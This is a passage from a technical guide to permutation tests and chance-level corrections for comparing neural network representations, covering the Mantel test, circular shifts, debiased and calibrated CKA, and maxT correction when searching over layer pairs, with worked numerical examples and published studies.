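| 1,000 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

Leaving out the "+1" hardly matters for a single test at the 0.05 level if K is large. Kalinina and colleagues print the formula without it, but they suggest around 10,000 shuffles, which gives a false-positive rate of 5.01%. The error matters more when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and these will stay significant after any correction for multiple tests.

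The "+1" makes the test slightly too conservative when the random shuffles may repeat each other or the true pairing. One of Phipson and Smyth's examples has 252 possible arrangements, and none of 100 random shuffles scores as high as the data. The exact p-value is 0.0080, and the formula gives 0.0099. The difference is negligible for 1,024 photographs and 1,024 captions, because the number of ways to pair them has 2,640 digits.

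### Shuffling rows, not distances

The score in the four-input example uses six distances from each network. Shuffling those six numbers directly, instead of the four rows, would allow 720 arrangements. Only four of them have a sum of 144 or more, so the p-value would drop from 0.042 to 0.0056.

The smaller p-value is wrong because most of those arrangements could never occur. The one with the highest sum, 145, would put A and D 9 apart in Y, with B 2 from A and 7 from D, and C 4 from A and 5 from D. B and C would then have to lie on the line between A and D, at positions 2 and 4. That would put them 2 apart, but in this arrangement the distance between them is 3. Moving one input changes three of the six distances, so the distances are not independent evidence.

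The problem grows with the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 distances. If these were all independent, as a standard correlation test requires, the correlation between unrelated tables would typically differ from zero by about 0.0014. But some inputs may be far from everything else, which makes all 1,023 of each one's distances large. If such differences between inputs account for half the variance of the distances in each network, the typical difference from zero is about 0.016, eleven times as large.

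Schnell (1985) explains the same difficulty for studies of animal behaviour, where the data are associations between pairs of individuals, and recommends a method that Nathan Mantel published in 1967. To study whether cases of a disease cluster in space and time, Mantel tested whether a table of the distances between cases was related to a table of the times between them. His method is now called the Mantel test. To get the reference distribution, a researcher reorders the rows of one table and applies the same new order to its columns. Northern Kentucky University's *Mantel's method* notes that this is equivalent to scrambling the original observations and recomputing the table, so RSA with shuffled rows is a Mantel test.

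### How many shuffles to use

The smallest p-value that K shuffles can produce is 1/(K + 1), so a result at the 0.05 level needs at least 19 shuffles and one at the 0.001 level needs at least 999. The Mantel test function in a UCLA tutorial uses 99 by default, and with the default it can't give a p-value below 0.01. Someone who tests 204 pairs of models and divides the 0.05 cut-off equally among them needs at least 4,079 shuffles for each pair.

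The test is still valid when K is small, and Phipson and Smyth stress that it loses only power. But a small K does make the result depend on luck. Suppose 4% of all pairings score at least as high as the true one. A researcher would then get a p-value of 0.05 or less in roughly seven runs out of ten with 199 shuffles, and in practically every run with 9,999. Choosing K in advance also matters, because someone who keeps adding shuffles until the p-value falls below 0.05 will find more false positives than the proof allows.

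Gröger and colleagues used 50 random seeds to check how many shuffles their calibrated scores need. To set the zero point of the calibrated scale, they sort the observed score and all the shuffled scores from lowest to highest and take one as the threshold. With 199 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, it is the 190th of the 200 scores. The threshold stabilised by about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores of unrelated data by 100 to 200. They recommend at least 200 shuffles, which is sensible for estimating a threshold at the 0.05 level but too few for very small p-values. With the 500 shuffles they used for image and language models, the lowest possible p-value was about 0.002, and most of the 204 pairs reached it.

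Extra shuffles usually take little compute. CKA, RSA and mutual kNN use only a table of similarities, distances or neighbours from each network. Shuffling the inputs relabels a table but doesn't change its entries, so a researcher can build both tables once and reuse them for every shuffle.

For n inputs and a layer of width d, building a similarity table takes about n²d multiplications, and each shuffled CKA score takes about n². For a layer of 5,120 units, 200 shuffles therefore take less than 4% as many multiplications as building the table. Each shuffled mutual kNN score only requires looking up n × k neighbours. Gröger and colleagues reused the tables and measured the extra time for 200 shuffles on an old consumer graphics card. It was 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual kNN.

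CCA, its variants and Procrustes distance don't have this advantage. Each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition, and the computation required can grow with the cube of the width. Gröger and colleagues therefore ran these measures on a smaller set of models.

### Approximations without shuffling

For some measures, a formula can replace the shuffling. Let A and B be the centred similarity tables of the two networks. The average CKA over all possible pairings is exactly

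tr(A) × tr(B) / [(n − 1) × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖],

with tr and ‖·‖ as in the formulas for HSIC and CKA. For the four inputs above, with linear similarities, this is 1/3. The true pairing has a linear CKA of 0.98 and the next-best pairing 0.87, so the exact p-value is again 1/24.

A p-value also needs the shape of the distribution. HSIC can't be negative, and its scores for unrelated data usually have a long tail on the right. In 2007 Arthur Gretton and co-authors proposed approximating this shape with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero and has two parameters. If the null distribution has mean m and variance v, the matching curve has

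shape = m² / v and scale = v / m.

Formulas can estimate both m and v without shuffling. The p-value is the area under the curve beyond the observed score. The method also works for CKA, because CKA is HSIC divided by a number that shuffling doesn't change.

In the four-input example, the 24 CKA scores have a mean of 0.333 and a variance of 0.087. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance gives a p-value of about 0.040, close to the exact 0.042. But this agreement is mostly luck, because 0.037 of the 0.040 comes from values above 1, the maximum possible CKA score. The approximation is meant for larger samples, and it is hardest to trust for very small p-values, which depend on the far end of the tail.

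Gröger and colleagues decided against formulas of this kind because, they argue, closed-form results depend on the distribution of the activations and on how a researcher centres, whitens or scales them, and the errors can be large in ordinary-sized samples. They also tried a common shortcut, expressing a score as the number of standard deviations above the average shuffled score, and found that it can mislead when the null distribution is skewed, as it is for CKA in wide layers.

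The gamma approximation also assumes independent inputs, and it doesn't apply to neighbour counts or to the highest score over many layers. Since a shuffled CKA score takes so little compute, the approximation is mainly useful for screening a very large number of comparisons.

### Inputs that depend on one another

In ecology, the rows in a Mantel test are often places, and they are not independent because nearby places tend to be alike in many ways at once, which ecologists call spatial autocorrelation. Rainfall and the genes of a local plant, for example, may both vary smoothly across a region without being related. Shuffling the places then causes false positives, as with the film and the unrelated sound recording.

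Guillot and Rousset's *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) used simulated data to measure how spatial autocorrelation affects the Mantel test. The test worked well when neither variable had any spatial structure. With the strongest autocorrelation they tried, a test with a 5% cut-off had a false-positive rate of 25% to 40%. In a more realistic simulation, the rate was 27.5% over 200 runs.

A popular remedy is the *partial* Mantel test, which first removes from both tables whatever geographic distance can predict. Guillot and Rousset found that this helps if the only spatial structure is a steady trend, such as rainfall increasing from west to east. It doesn't help with autocorrelation, because the values left after the removal are still similar at neighboring places. A comparison of neural networks that subtracts the effect of, say, the time between two video frames is likely to have the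 same problem.

### Moving inputs in blocks

Suppose 1,000 photographs have five captions each, and a researcher enters every photograph five times to get 5,000 pairs. In the image network, each row's four nearest neighbours are the other copies of the same photograph. In the text network, they may well be that photograph's other four captions. If so, mutual kNN with k = 4 is 1, compared with an average of 0.0008 for shuffled rows, and the p-value is as low as K shuffles allow. The safer remedy is to change how the rows are shuffled.

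The score would be just as high if every photograph had the five captions of some other photograph. If the shuffle moves each set of five captions as a unit, every shuffled score is also 1, and so is the p-value. A simpler option is to average the embeddings of the five captions, or keep only one caption, so that each photograph has one row. Near-duplicates should be handled the same way, by keeping one row from each group or moving the group as a unit.

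Moving whole blocks also suits video. If the inputs are frames from ten independent films of equal length, a researcher can shuffle the films and keep each film's frames in order. There are 3,628,800 ways to do this, which is enough for the test. With three films there are only six, so the p-value can't be below 1/6, or about 0.17, however many frames each film has.

Shuffling within blocks, as in a test of the known-factor null, rules out relations that come only from differences between the blocks. Suppose half the photographs come from a news site and half from an online shop, and the two sites have different photograph and caption styles. If captions are shuffled only within each site, this difference can't cause a rejection. But the rows within each block must be exchangeable, so this wouldn't work for consecutive video frames.

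Both kinds of shuffle form a group, as Hemerik and Goeman require, provided that blocks only change places with blocks of the same size.

| Inputs | What to shuffle | Possible arrangements | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| n separate photographs, one caption each | Single rows | n! | The pairs are independent draws |
| 1,000 photographs, five captions each | Whole sets of captions | 1,000! | The photographs are independent draws |
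| Ten films of equal length | Whole films | 10! | The films are interchangeable |
| Photographs from two sites | Rows within each site | n₁! × n₂! | Pairs from one site are independent draws |
| One recording of n time windows | The starting point | n | The recording behaves alike throughout |

### Circular shifts

One long recording has no natural blocks. A *circular shift* moves every row of Y forward by d places and returns rows that pass the end to the beginning. With five time windows and d = 2, the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes 4, 5, 1, 2, 3. Except at the join, every window keeps its neighbours in time, so the shift preserves Y's smoothness and changes only its alignment with X.

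Suppose two unrelated recordings each drift slowly through a cycle, and in both networks the representations of six successive windows lie, in order, at the corners of a regular hexagon. The two tables of distances are identical. Of the 720 ways to shuffle the windows freely, 12 preserve all the distances, so a free shuffle gives a p-value of 12/720, or 0.017. All six circular shifts preserve the distances, so a test that uses only those shifts gives a p-value of 6/6, or 1.

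With n windows there are only n − 1 shifts besides the true alignment. A researcher can try them all, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/n, and lowering it requires a longer recording. Very small shifts leave much of the true alignment in place, since a scene in a film may last for several windows. This raises some of the scores from shifted data and makes the test slightly conservative.

Circular shifts require a *stationary* recording, one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change from beginning to end. If both recordings drift steadily in one direction, the six windows lie along a straight line in each network. The tables again match perfectly at the true alignment, but any shift puts the end of one recording next to its beginning and lowers the score. The p-value is then 1/n for n windows, so with 20 or more windows the test finds a relation at the 0.05 level between two recordings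 that merely drift. Removing the trend from each recording before the test reduces this risk.

### A test on recordings of brain activity

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) used circular shifts to compare models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The researchers took recordings from six people who had watched the same three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, divided them into windows, and passed the windows through 14 EEG models from five families. They compared the representations using mutual kNN with k = 5 and linear CKA, taking the best score over all pairs of layers and applying each shift to every layer at once.

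Free shuffling would have been a poor choice because brain activity changes gradually and some neighbouring windows shared part of a caption. With 1,080 windows of ten seconds, the smallest possible p-value was 1/1,080, or about 0.0009. The test assumes approximate stationarity, which is questionable over three hours of television, since viewers tire and the contact between electrodes and scalp can change.

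Of the 78 pairs of EEG models from different families, all 78 were significant at the 0.05 level with mutual kNN and 75 with CKA. By chance, about four pairs would be significant on each measure. The result is unsurprising, since both models in each pair processed recordings of the same brain activity.

Mutual kNN between FEMBA, a family of EEG models, and the image model DINOv2 increased with the size of the EEG model. This is consistent with the convergence that Huh and colleagues predicted, but the scores for shifted recordings increased at a comparable rate. Unshifted recordings still scored significantly higher in all but one comparison, but their lead did not grow consistently with model size. Waehner and colleagues conclude that the larger models were more sensitive to slow changes over time, not more closely aligned with the images.

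A free shuffle would have hidden this, because the average mutual kNN over all free shuffles is k/(n − 1) whatever the model. The baseline would have stayed flat, and the whole increase would have looked like alignment. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared image and language models with brain scans from the same viewers. The scores were much further above the baseline than for EEG, but within each model family the baseline again rose almost in parallel with the scores.

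Waehner and colleagues also ranked the EEG models by how accurately a linear model could predict 16 standard features of the signal from their representations. Compared with others in their family, higher-ranked models were more similar to models from other families, by both mutual kNN (p = 0.003) and CKA (p = 0.007). They also tended to be more similar to language models by CKA, but not consistently by mutual kNN. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for images and text, where the trend survived calibration for mutual kNN and mostly disappeared for CKA. Waehner and colleagues suggest that simple sensory features determine which EEG windows are neighbours, while CKA picks up weaker similarities in meaning spread over the whole recording. They did not test this explanation, and their study used only 14 models and one television series, so the difference may not hold for other data.

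## Why unrelated representations can score high

In the EEG study, misaligned recordings scored above zero because brain activity changes slowly. But some measures give unrelated representations a high score even when the inputs are drawn independently. A measure's *chance level* is the average score it gives to unrelated representations. For linear CKA, this can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the number of inputs and the number of directions in which the activations vary.

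A high chance level doesn't invalidate a permutation test, because the shuffled scores are as inflated as the observed one. But it makes raw scores misleading as measures of how strongly two representations are related, and as a way to compare narrow models with wide ones.

### The chance level of linear CKA

Suppose two layers have d units each, and all their activations for n inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Linear CKA is

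‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

and we can work out the average size of each part:

1. Each of the d² entries of YᵀX is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. The positive and negative products mostly cancel, but the square of what remains averages n − 1. (Without centring it would be n.) So ‖YᵀX‖² averages (n − 1)d².
2. The d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries of XᵀX are sums of the same kind, and their squares add up to about (n − 1)d(d − 1).
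3. The d diagonal entries of XᵀX are sums of squares, so nothing cancels. The square of each averages (n − 1)(n + 1), which makes (n − 1)d(n + 1) in total.
4. Adding steps 2 and 3 gives (n − 1)d(n + d) for ‖XᵀX‖², and the same for ‖YᵀY‖².

Dividing the first result by the last gives

chance level ≈ (n − 1)d² / [(n − 1)d(n + d)] = d / (n + d).

| Inputs, n | Width, d | Chance level of linear CKA |
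|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 0.95 |

Gröger and colleagues prove the result in step 1 and say the chance level grows like d/n. This holds for narrow layers, but in wide layers the growth levels off as the score approaches 1.

In the table of similarities between inputs, each diagonal entry is an input's similarity to itself, which is about d. The other entries are typically about √d in size. With 8,192 units, the diagonal entries are about 8,192 and the others about 91. Both networks' tables therefore have much larger values on the diagonal than elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the inputs were. Shuffling can't change this, because each input is still most similar to itself.

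If the layers have different widths, the chance level is

√[ d_X d_Y / ((n + d_X)(n + d_Y)) ],

a formula that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) give in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the effect by comparing a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Over that range the formula rises from 0.07 to 0.71, although none of the tables had anything to do with each other.

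### Real layers vary along fewer directions

Real activations are not independent from unit to unit. Many units rise and fall together, so a layer with 4,096 units may vary along far fewer directions. We can measure this with the *effective number of dimensions*, also known as the participation ratio:

g = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components in the sample. If m components have equal variance and the rest have none, g is m. The exact formula for the average CKA over all pairings, from the section on the permutation test, can then be rewritten as

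chance level = √(g_X × g_Y) / (n − 1).

In the four-input example worked by hand, each network had one unit, so the chance level is 1/3, as before. Since n inputs can't vary along more than n − 1 directions, the chance level never exceeds 1. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) also concludes that the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA, is high for unrelated data if the sample is small or the data vary in many directions.

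The chance level can be far lower than the Gaussian formula predicts. Suppose one direction of a 4,096-unit layer accounts for half the variance, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining directions. The effective number of dimensions is then about 4. With 1,024 inputs and two such layers, the chance level is about 0.004, whereas the Gaussian formula, d/(n + d), gives 0.80. The width of a layer is therefore a poor guide to its chance level, which researchers have to estimate from the activations, by shuffling or with the exact formula.

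Murphy and colleagues' brain data show why such an estimate is needed. They compared layers of two image networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at photographs of 720 kinds of object. In most brain regions, raw CKA was only slightly higher for the true pairing than for shuffled scans, and with magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG) the two were equal. Someone who saw only the raw scores for the true pairing might have concluded that the networks and the brain had a good deal in common.

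Random numbers in tables of the same shape also scored high, but their scores differed from those of the shuffled scans. Murphy and colleagues suggest that raw CKA also responds to a general pattern typical of brain data. A simpler explanation is that the random numbers and the shuffled scans differ in their effective number of dimensions. Shuffling a scan leaves that number unchanged, while replacing the scan with independent random numbers raises it. Matching the random numbers to the mean and spread of each measuring point made no difference, probably because they still lacked the correlations between points.

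### Neighbour counts, RSA and the other measures

The chance level of mutual kNN doesn't depend on layer width. After a random shuffle, an input's k neighbours in Y are equally likely to be any k of the other n − 1 inputs, so each of its neighbours in X has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, whether the layers have 128 units or 8,192.

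The spread is small too. Gröger and colleagues show that the number of common neighbours for one input has a variance of

k²(n − 1 − k)² / [(n − 1)²(n − 2)],

which is about 0.096 here, or a standard deviation of 0.31 neighbours. If the inputs were independent of each other, the standard deviation of the average score would be about 0.001, and a score above roughly 0.0114 would be significant at the 0.05 level. The inputs aren't quite independent. In wide layers a few of them tend to turn up in many neighbour lists, and the score jumps whenever a shuffle matches two of these popular inputs. That widens the spread but leaves the average where it was.

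RSA's chance level, averaged over all pairings, is exactly zero because RSA leaves out the diagonal and the correlation subtracts the mean of each list of distances. In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA was the only measure that did not drift with width.

The next table gives approximate chance levels for independent Gaussian activations on 1,024 inputs. The Procrustes values use the similarity form, which is the scaled nuclear norm.

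| Measure | Formula | Width 128 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | d/(n + d) | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | d/(n − 1), at most 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Procrustes | about 0.85√(d/n) if d is much smaller than n | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | k/(n − 1) | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 2/n | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The CCA row can be misleading, because Gröger and colleagues found that the mean correlation peaks when d is close to n and then falls as the layers get wider. This is probably because they divided the sum of the correlations by d. Only n − 1 of the correlations can be above zero, so the mean shrinks as d grows, even though those n − 1 correlations all equal 1 whether or not the representations are related.

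Unrelated representations get higher mutual kNN scores when there are fewer inputs. With k = 10, the chance level is 0.079 for 128 inputs and 0.0024 for 4,096. A raw score of 0.08 would therefore be roughly the chance level with 128 inputs, but more than thirty times the chance level with 4,096.

### Debiased CKA

Since the trouble comes from comparing inputs with themselves, one remedy is to leave those comparisons out. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two similarity tables, not centred, with their diagonals set to zero. Le Song and co-authors derived this estimator of HSIC:

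HSICᵤ = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

Here 1 is a list of n ones, so 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all the entries of K̃. The first term multiplies matching similarities, the other two centre them, and the constants adjust for the missing diagonals. *Debiased CKA* is the usual CKA formula with HSICᵤ in place of HSIC throughout. Kornblith and colleagues added it to an updated version of their paper, but researchers continued to publish results using raw CKA.

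The average of debiased CKA over all pairings is exactly zero, whatever the data. Individual scores can be negative, and the possible range is −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. (Strictly, only the estimate of HSIC is unbiased. CKA divides by a square root of two more estimates, which brings back a small bias.)

In Murphy and colleagues' data, debiased CKA was close to zero for random numbers and for shuffled scans. For correctly paired scans, it was positive in some brain regions and showed the pattern known from earlier research, with early visual areas most similar to the early layers of image networks. This pattern was not visible in the raw CKA scores. For the MEG recordings, debiased CKA showed no similarity, so the raw scores there had been entirely due to chance.

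### When only some of the units are recorded

Neuroscientists have a second sampling problem, because they record a few hundred neurons out of millions. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too *low*. If the neurons all vary equally, its average is approximately

true CKA / √[ (1 + (γ_X − 1)/q_X) × (1 + (γ_Y − 1)/q_Y) ],

where q is the number of recorded neurons and γ is the effective number of dimensions of the whole population over unlimited inputs. Suppose two populations have identical geometry with 300 equally important dimensions, and a researcher records 200 neurons from each. The true CKA is 1, but debiased CKA averages 1/(1 + 299/200), or 0.40.

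Their correction follows the same logic as before, leaving out the products in CKA's denominator that multiply each recorded neuron by itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys. They first split the electrodes in one brain region of one animal into two groups, whose true similarity should be about 1. Raw and debiased CKA were well below that and varied with the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected similarity was about 0.6 in the first visual area and 0.3 in the area that responds to whole objects.

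Chun and colleagues also point out that debiased CKA is zero on random data because it corrects for the limited number of *inputs*. The number of neurons still matters, as becomes clear when the true similarity isn't zero.

Researchers comparing two artificial networks can usually record every unit, so they don't need this second correction, and it can mislead them. When Gröger and colleagues applied it to synthetic layers with a common signal plus noise, the corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. This is probably because the correction estimates the similarity of an unlimited population of units. Noise that is independent in every unit averages out over that population, leaving only the common signal, but it is part of the representation in the layers being compared.

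### The calibrated score

Debiasing works only for CKA and its relatives. Gröger and colleagues wanted a correction for any measure with a known maximum, and built one from the permutation test:

calibrated score = max[ (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 ].

Here s is the observed score, s_max is the highest possible score (usually 1), and τ is the threshold score of the permutation test. Gröger and colleagues have released a Python package that does the calculation for any similarity function.

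To test it, they generated independent representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs (n) and 128 to 2,048 units (d), from normal and heavier-tailed distributions, and used 200 shuffles each time. Across these sizes, d/(n + d) runs from 0.03 to 0.94. Raw CKA rose with this ratio, but the calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the test rejected independence in no more than 5% of cases. When they added a common signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

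Gröger and colleagues also checked pairs of real image models within two families, using the same 1,024 images throughout. The threshold τ rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). They attribute this to width alone because the number of inputs was fixed. But width probably acts through the effective number of dimensions, which may also depend on other things that change with model size.

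Subtracting the average shuffled score instead of the threshold worked about as well in the paper's comparisons. With the threshold, any score above zero is significant, but all insignificant scores become zero. A researcher therefore can't tell a score just below the threshold from one far below chance, as they can with debiased CKA.

### The same relation at two widths

Width also inflates the scores of networks that are related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two layers in which matching units have a correlation of ρ. Linear CKA would be ρ² with unlimited inputs, but with a fixed number of inputs, raw CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however small ρ is.

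Take ρ = 0.5, so that the true CKA is 0.25. If c is the chance level d/(n + d), the derivation above extends to

raw CKA ≈ c + (1 − c) × true CKA.

For 1,024 inputs, this gives:

| | Width 1,024 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level, c | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Raw CKA | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Raw CKA minus chance level | 0.125 | 0.028 |
| Largest possible difference, 1 − c | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Difference as a share of the largest possible | 0.25 | 0.25 |

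The relation is equally strong in both columns, but raw CKA is much higher for the wider pair. Even two unrelated layers of 8,192 units would score 0.89, more than the related layers of 1,024 units. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling recovers the true value for both pairs.

The calibrated score is slightly lower because τ is above the average shuffled score. In this example, the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of about √2/(n + d), so the calibrated score is about 0.248 for both widths.

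Rescaling divides by 1 − c, where c is the chance level, and this number is small for a wide layer. At a width of 8,192, the division multiplies any error in the raw score by nine, and with 200 inputs and 4,096 units by more than twenty. For Gaussian data, greater width doesn't increase the variation between shuffles after rescaling, because the raw variation shrinks at the same rate as 1 − c. But some errors, such as rounding, don't shrink with width. If a paper gives a raw CKA of 0.92 and a chance level of 0.89, both rounded to two decimals, the rescaled score could be anything from 0.19 to 0.35. Applying the Gaussian formula to real activations, instead of shuffling them, can cause much larger errors.

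In a simulation with 1,024 inputs, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely. Their synthetic layers had equal widths, though, and the two scores diverge when the widths are very different. Suppose one layer has 8,192 independent units and another is an exact copy of 128 of them. The true CKA is 0.125, and debiased CKA matches it on average. Raw CKA is about 0.354 and the chance level is 0.314, so calibrated CKA is only 0.057. Calibration rescales the raw score on the assumption that it could reach 1, but two layers with such different numbers of dimensions can't score that high. When comparing a narrow image model with a wide language model, it is safer to report debiased CKA as well.

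### Model fingerprinting with 200 inputs

Developers of language models sometimes want to know whether another model is a modified copy of theirs. One approach, *fingerprinting*, compares the two models' internal representations and treats high similarity as evidence of copying. The REEF method does this using CKA and 200 test inputs. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, point out that raw CKA is least reliable in this setting.

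They first generated two unrelated Gaussian representations with 200 inputs and 8,192 units. Raw CKA was 0.976, as the formula d/(n + d) predicts, and debiased CKA was 0.001. According to Tang and colleagues, a score below 0.5 in REEF is a sign that two models are unrelated, so the raw score would have made these random representations look closely related.

They then applied REEF to 14 real models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models. They counted the two versions of each model as related and all other pairs as unrelated.

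| | Raw CKA, average | Debiased CKA, average |
|---|---|---|
| Related pairs | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated pairs | 0.718 | 0.646 |

All the unrelated pairs had a raw score above 0.5, but debiasing lowered their average by only 0.07, which implies a chance level of about 0.2. With 200 inputs, that corresponds to about 40 effective dimensions. The Gaussian formula would have given a chance level of 0.95 for layers of 4,096 units, a common width for models of this size.

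Tang and colleagues found a real error in the simulation, but it explains little of the similarity between actual models. Scores for related and unrelated pairs still overlapped after debiasing. For example, the base model Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with an unrelated model and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

Training explains part of the similarity that remains after debiasing. In a separate comparison, Tang and colleagues found that debiased CKA averaged 0.69 across seven models with no common ancestry. When they replaced all the weights with random ones and passed the same 200 inputs through the models, the average was 0.46. Debiasing doesn't remove the similarity that comes from processing the same text.

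## Searching over layers and over many model pairs

The chance levels so far are for one layer of each network. But researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks are most alike, so they usually score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Herbst and colleagues, for example, found the best match between the image model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B at layers 21 and 30, with a mutual kNN of 0.143. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 24 × 32 = 768 pairs, and the best of 768 scores tends to be high even if the networks are unrelated.

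### How much the search adds

Suppose two networks are unrelated and every pair of layers has the same average score, μ. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit for the average of the highest score:

average best score ≤ μ + C × σ × √(log M).

Here M is the number of layer pairs, σ measures the spread of the scores, and C is a constant (3 is large enough). The proof assumes that each pair has a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²) of scoring t or more above μ. The probability that any of the M pairs does so is then at most M exp(−t²/2σ²), which is small once t is well above σ√(2 log M). The pairs don't have to be independent, so the limit also holds for neighbouring layers, which are usually alike.

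For 768 pairs, the limit is 7.7σ above the mean, or 3.9σ before the constants in the proof are rounded up. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best score would average about 3.2σ above the mean. This average grows slowly with the number of pairs, from 1.0σ for 4 pairs to 4.0σ for 16,384.

Gröger and colleagues simulated this range using pairs of artificial networks with 2 to 128 layers each. Every layer was independent Gaussian noise, with eight times as many units as inputs. The best raw CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2, even though the networks were unrelated.

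Searching can increase the best chance score by a small amount. With 1,024 inputs and 8,192 units, σ is about 0.00015, so searching over 128 layers instead of 2 should raise the best CKA by about 0.0005, compared with a chance level of 0.89. For mutual kNN with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the best of 768 unrelated pairs would average about 0.013 instead of 0.0098, still far below 0.143.

The search distorts p-values much more. For a single pair of layers, a mutual kNN score above roughly 0.0114 is significant at the 0.05 level, but about 38 of 768 unrelated pairs would exceed that threshold. If the pairs were independent, at least one false positive would be practically certain.

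Real layers also differ in their chance levels, which the formula doesn't account for. A search over raw CKA favours layers whose activations vary in many directions, and a deeper network has more such layers.

### Comparing maxima with maxima

The remedy is to repeat the search on shuffled data. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described the method, now called *maxT*, in 1993:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest, T₀.
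2. Put the captions in a random order, and use that same order for every layer of the text network.
3. Compute all the scores again and record only the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled maxima.
5. Compute the p-value as in the ordinary test, comparing T₀ with the shuffled maxima.

Here is an invented example with three pairs of layers and nine shuffles:

| Pairing | Layer pair A | Layer pair B | Layer pair C | Highest |
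|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shuffle 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Shuffle 6 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Shuffle 7 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Shuffle 8 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shuffle 9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

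Layer pair B has the best score, 0.42. Two of the nine shuffled maxima are higher, so the correct p-value is 3/10. Using only B's column, where no shuffled score is as high as 0.42, would give p = 1/10.

The highest of 768 scores is itself a similarity measure, computed from all the layers at once, so the usual proof for permutation tests applies to it. The same is true of the average of the ten best scores, or of a search over several values of k. After each shuffle, the researcher has to repeat every choice they made by looking at the true pairing.

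Using the same shuffled order for every layer keeps the layers within each network matched to one another and breaks only the link between the two networks. If each layer had its own order, neighbouring layers would no longer have similar scores. The shuffled maxima would then usually be too high, and the test would miss weak relations.

The alternative is a *Bonferroni correction*, which tests each pair of layers separately and divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 768 pairs the cut-off is 0.05/768, or about 0.000065, and a p-value that low requires at least 15,359 shuffles. MaxT needs only one set of a few hundred shuffles. Bonferroni also doesn't account for the similarity between neighbouring layers, so it is stricter than necessary. At the speeds Gröger and colleagues measured, 200 shuffles of all 768 pairs would take about 15 seconds for linear CKA and 40 seconds for mutual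 kNN.

### Why correcting each pair is not enough

Calibrating each pair of layers and then reporting the highest calibrated score doesn't correct for the search. With a cut-off of 0.05, up to 5% of unrelated pairs have a calibrated score above zero, and the search picks the highest of these. Debiased CKA has the same problem, because the highest of 768 scores can still be above zero even if each pair's score is zero on average. In the simulation by Gröger and colleagues, the highest of the individually calibrated scores still rose with depth, while the score calibrated against the maxima from shuffled data stayed stable.

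It still helps to correct each layer pair's score for chance before taking the maximum. Suppose the layers in pair A are unrelated and have a chance level of 0.60 for raw CKA. The layers in pair B are related, with a chance level of 0.10 and a score of 0.30 under the true pairing. The highest raw score is then about 0.60 for every pairing, so maxT can't detect the relation in pair B. With debiased CKA, pair A scores about 0 and pair B about 0.22, so maxT can detect it. Gröger and colleagues take maxima over raw scores, but they also ran their analysis with debiased CKA.

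Another way to put the pairs on one scale is to convert each score to its own p-value, then compare the smallest p-value with the smallest from each shuffled data set. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) analyses this method. It works best with many shuffles, because with only 500 shuffles and 768 pairs of layers, many shuffled data sets would tie at the lowest possible p-value.

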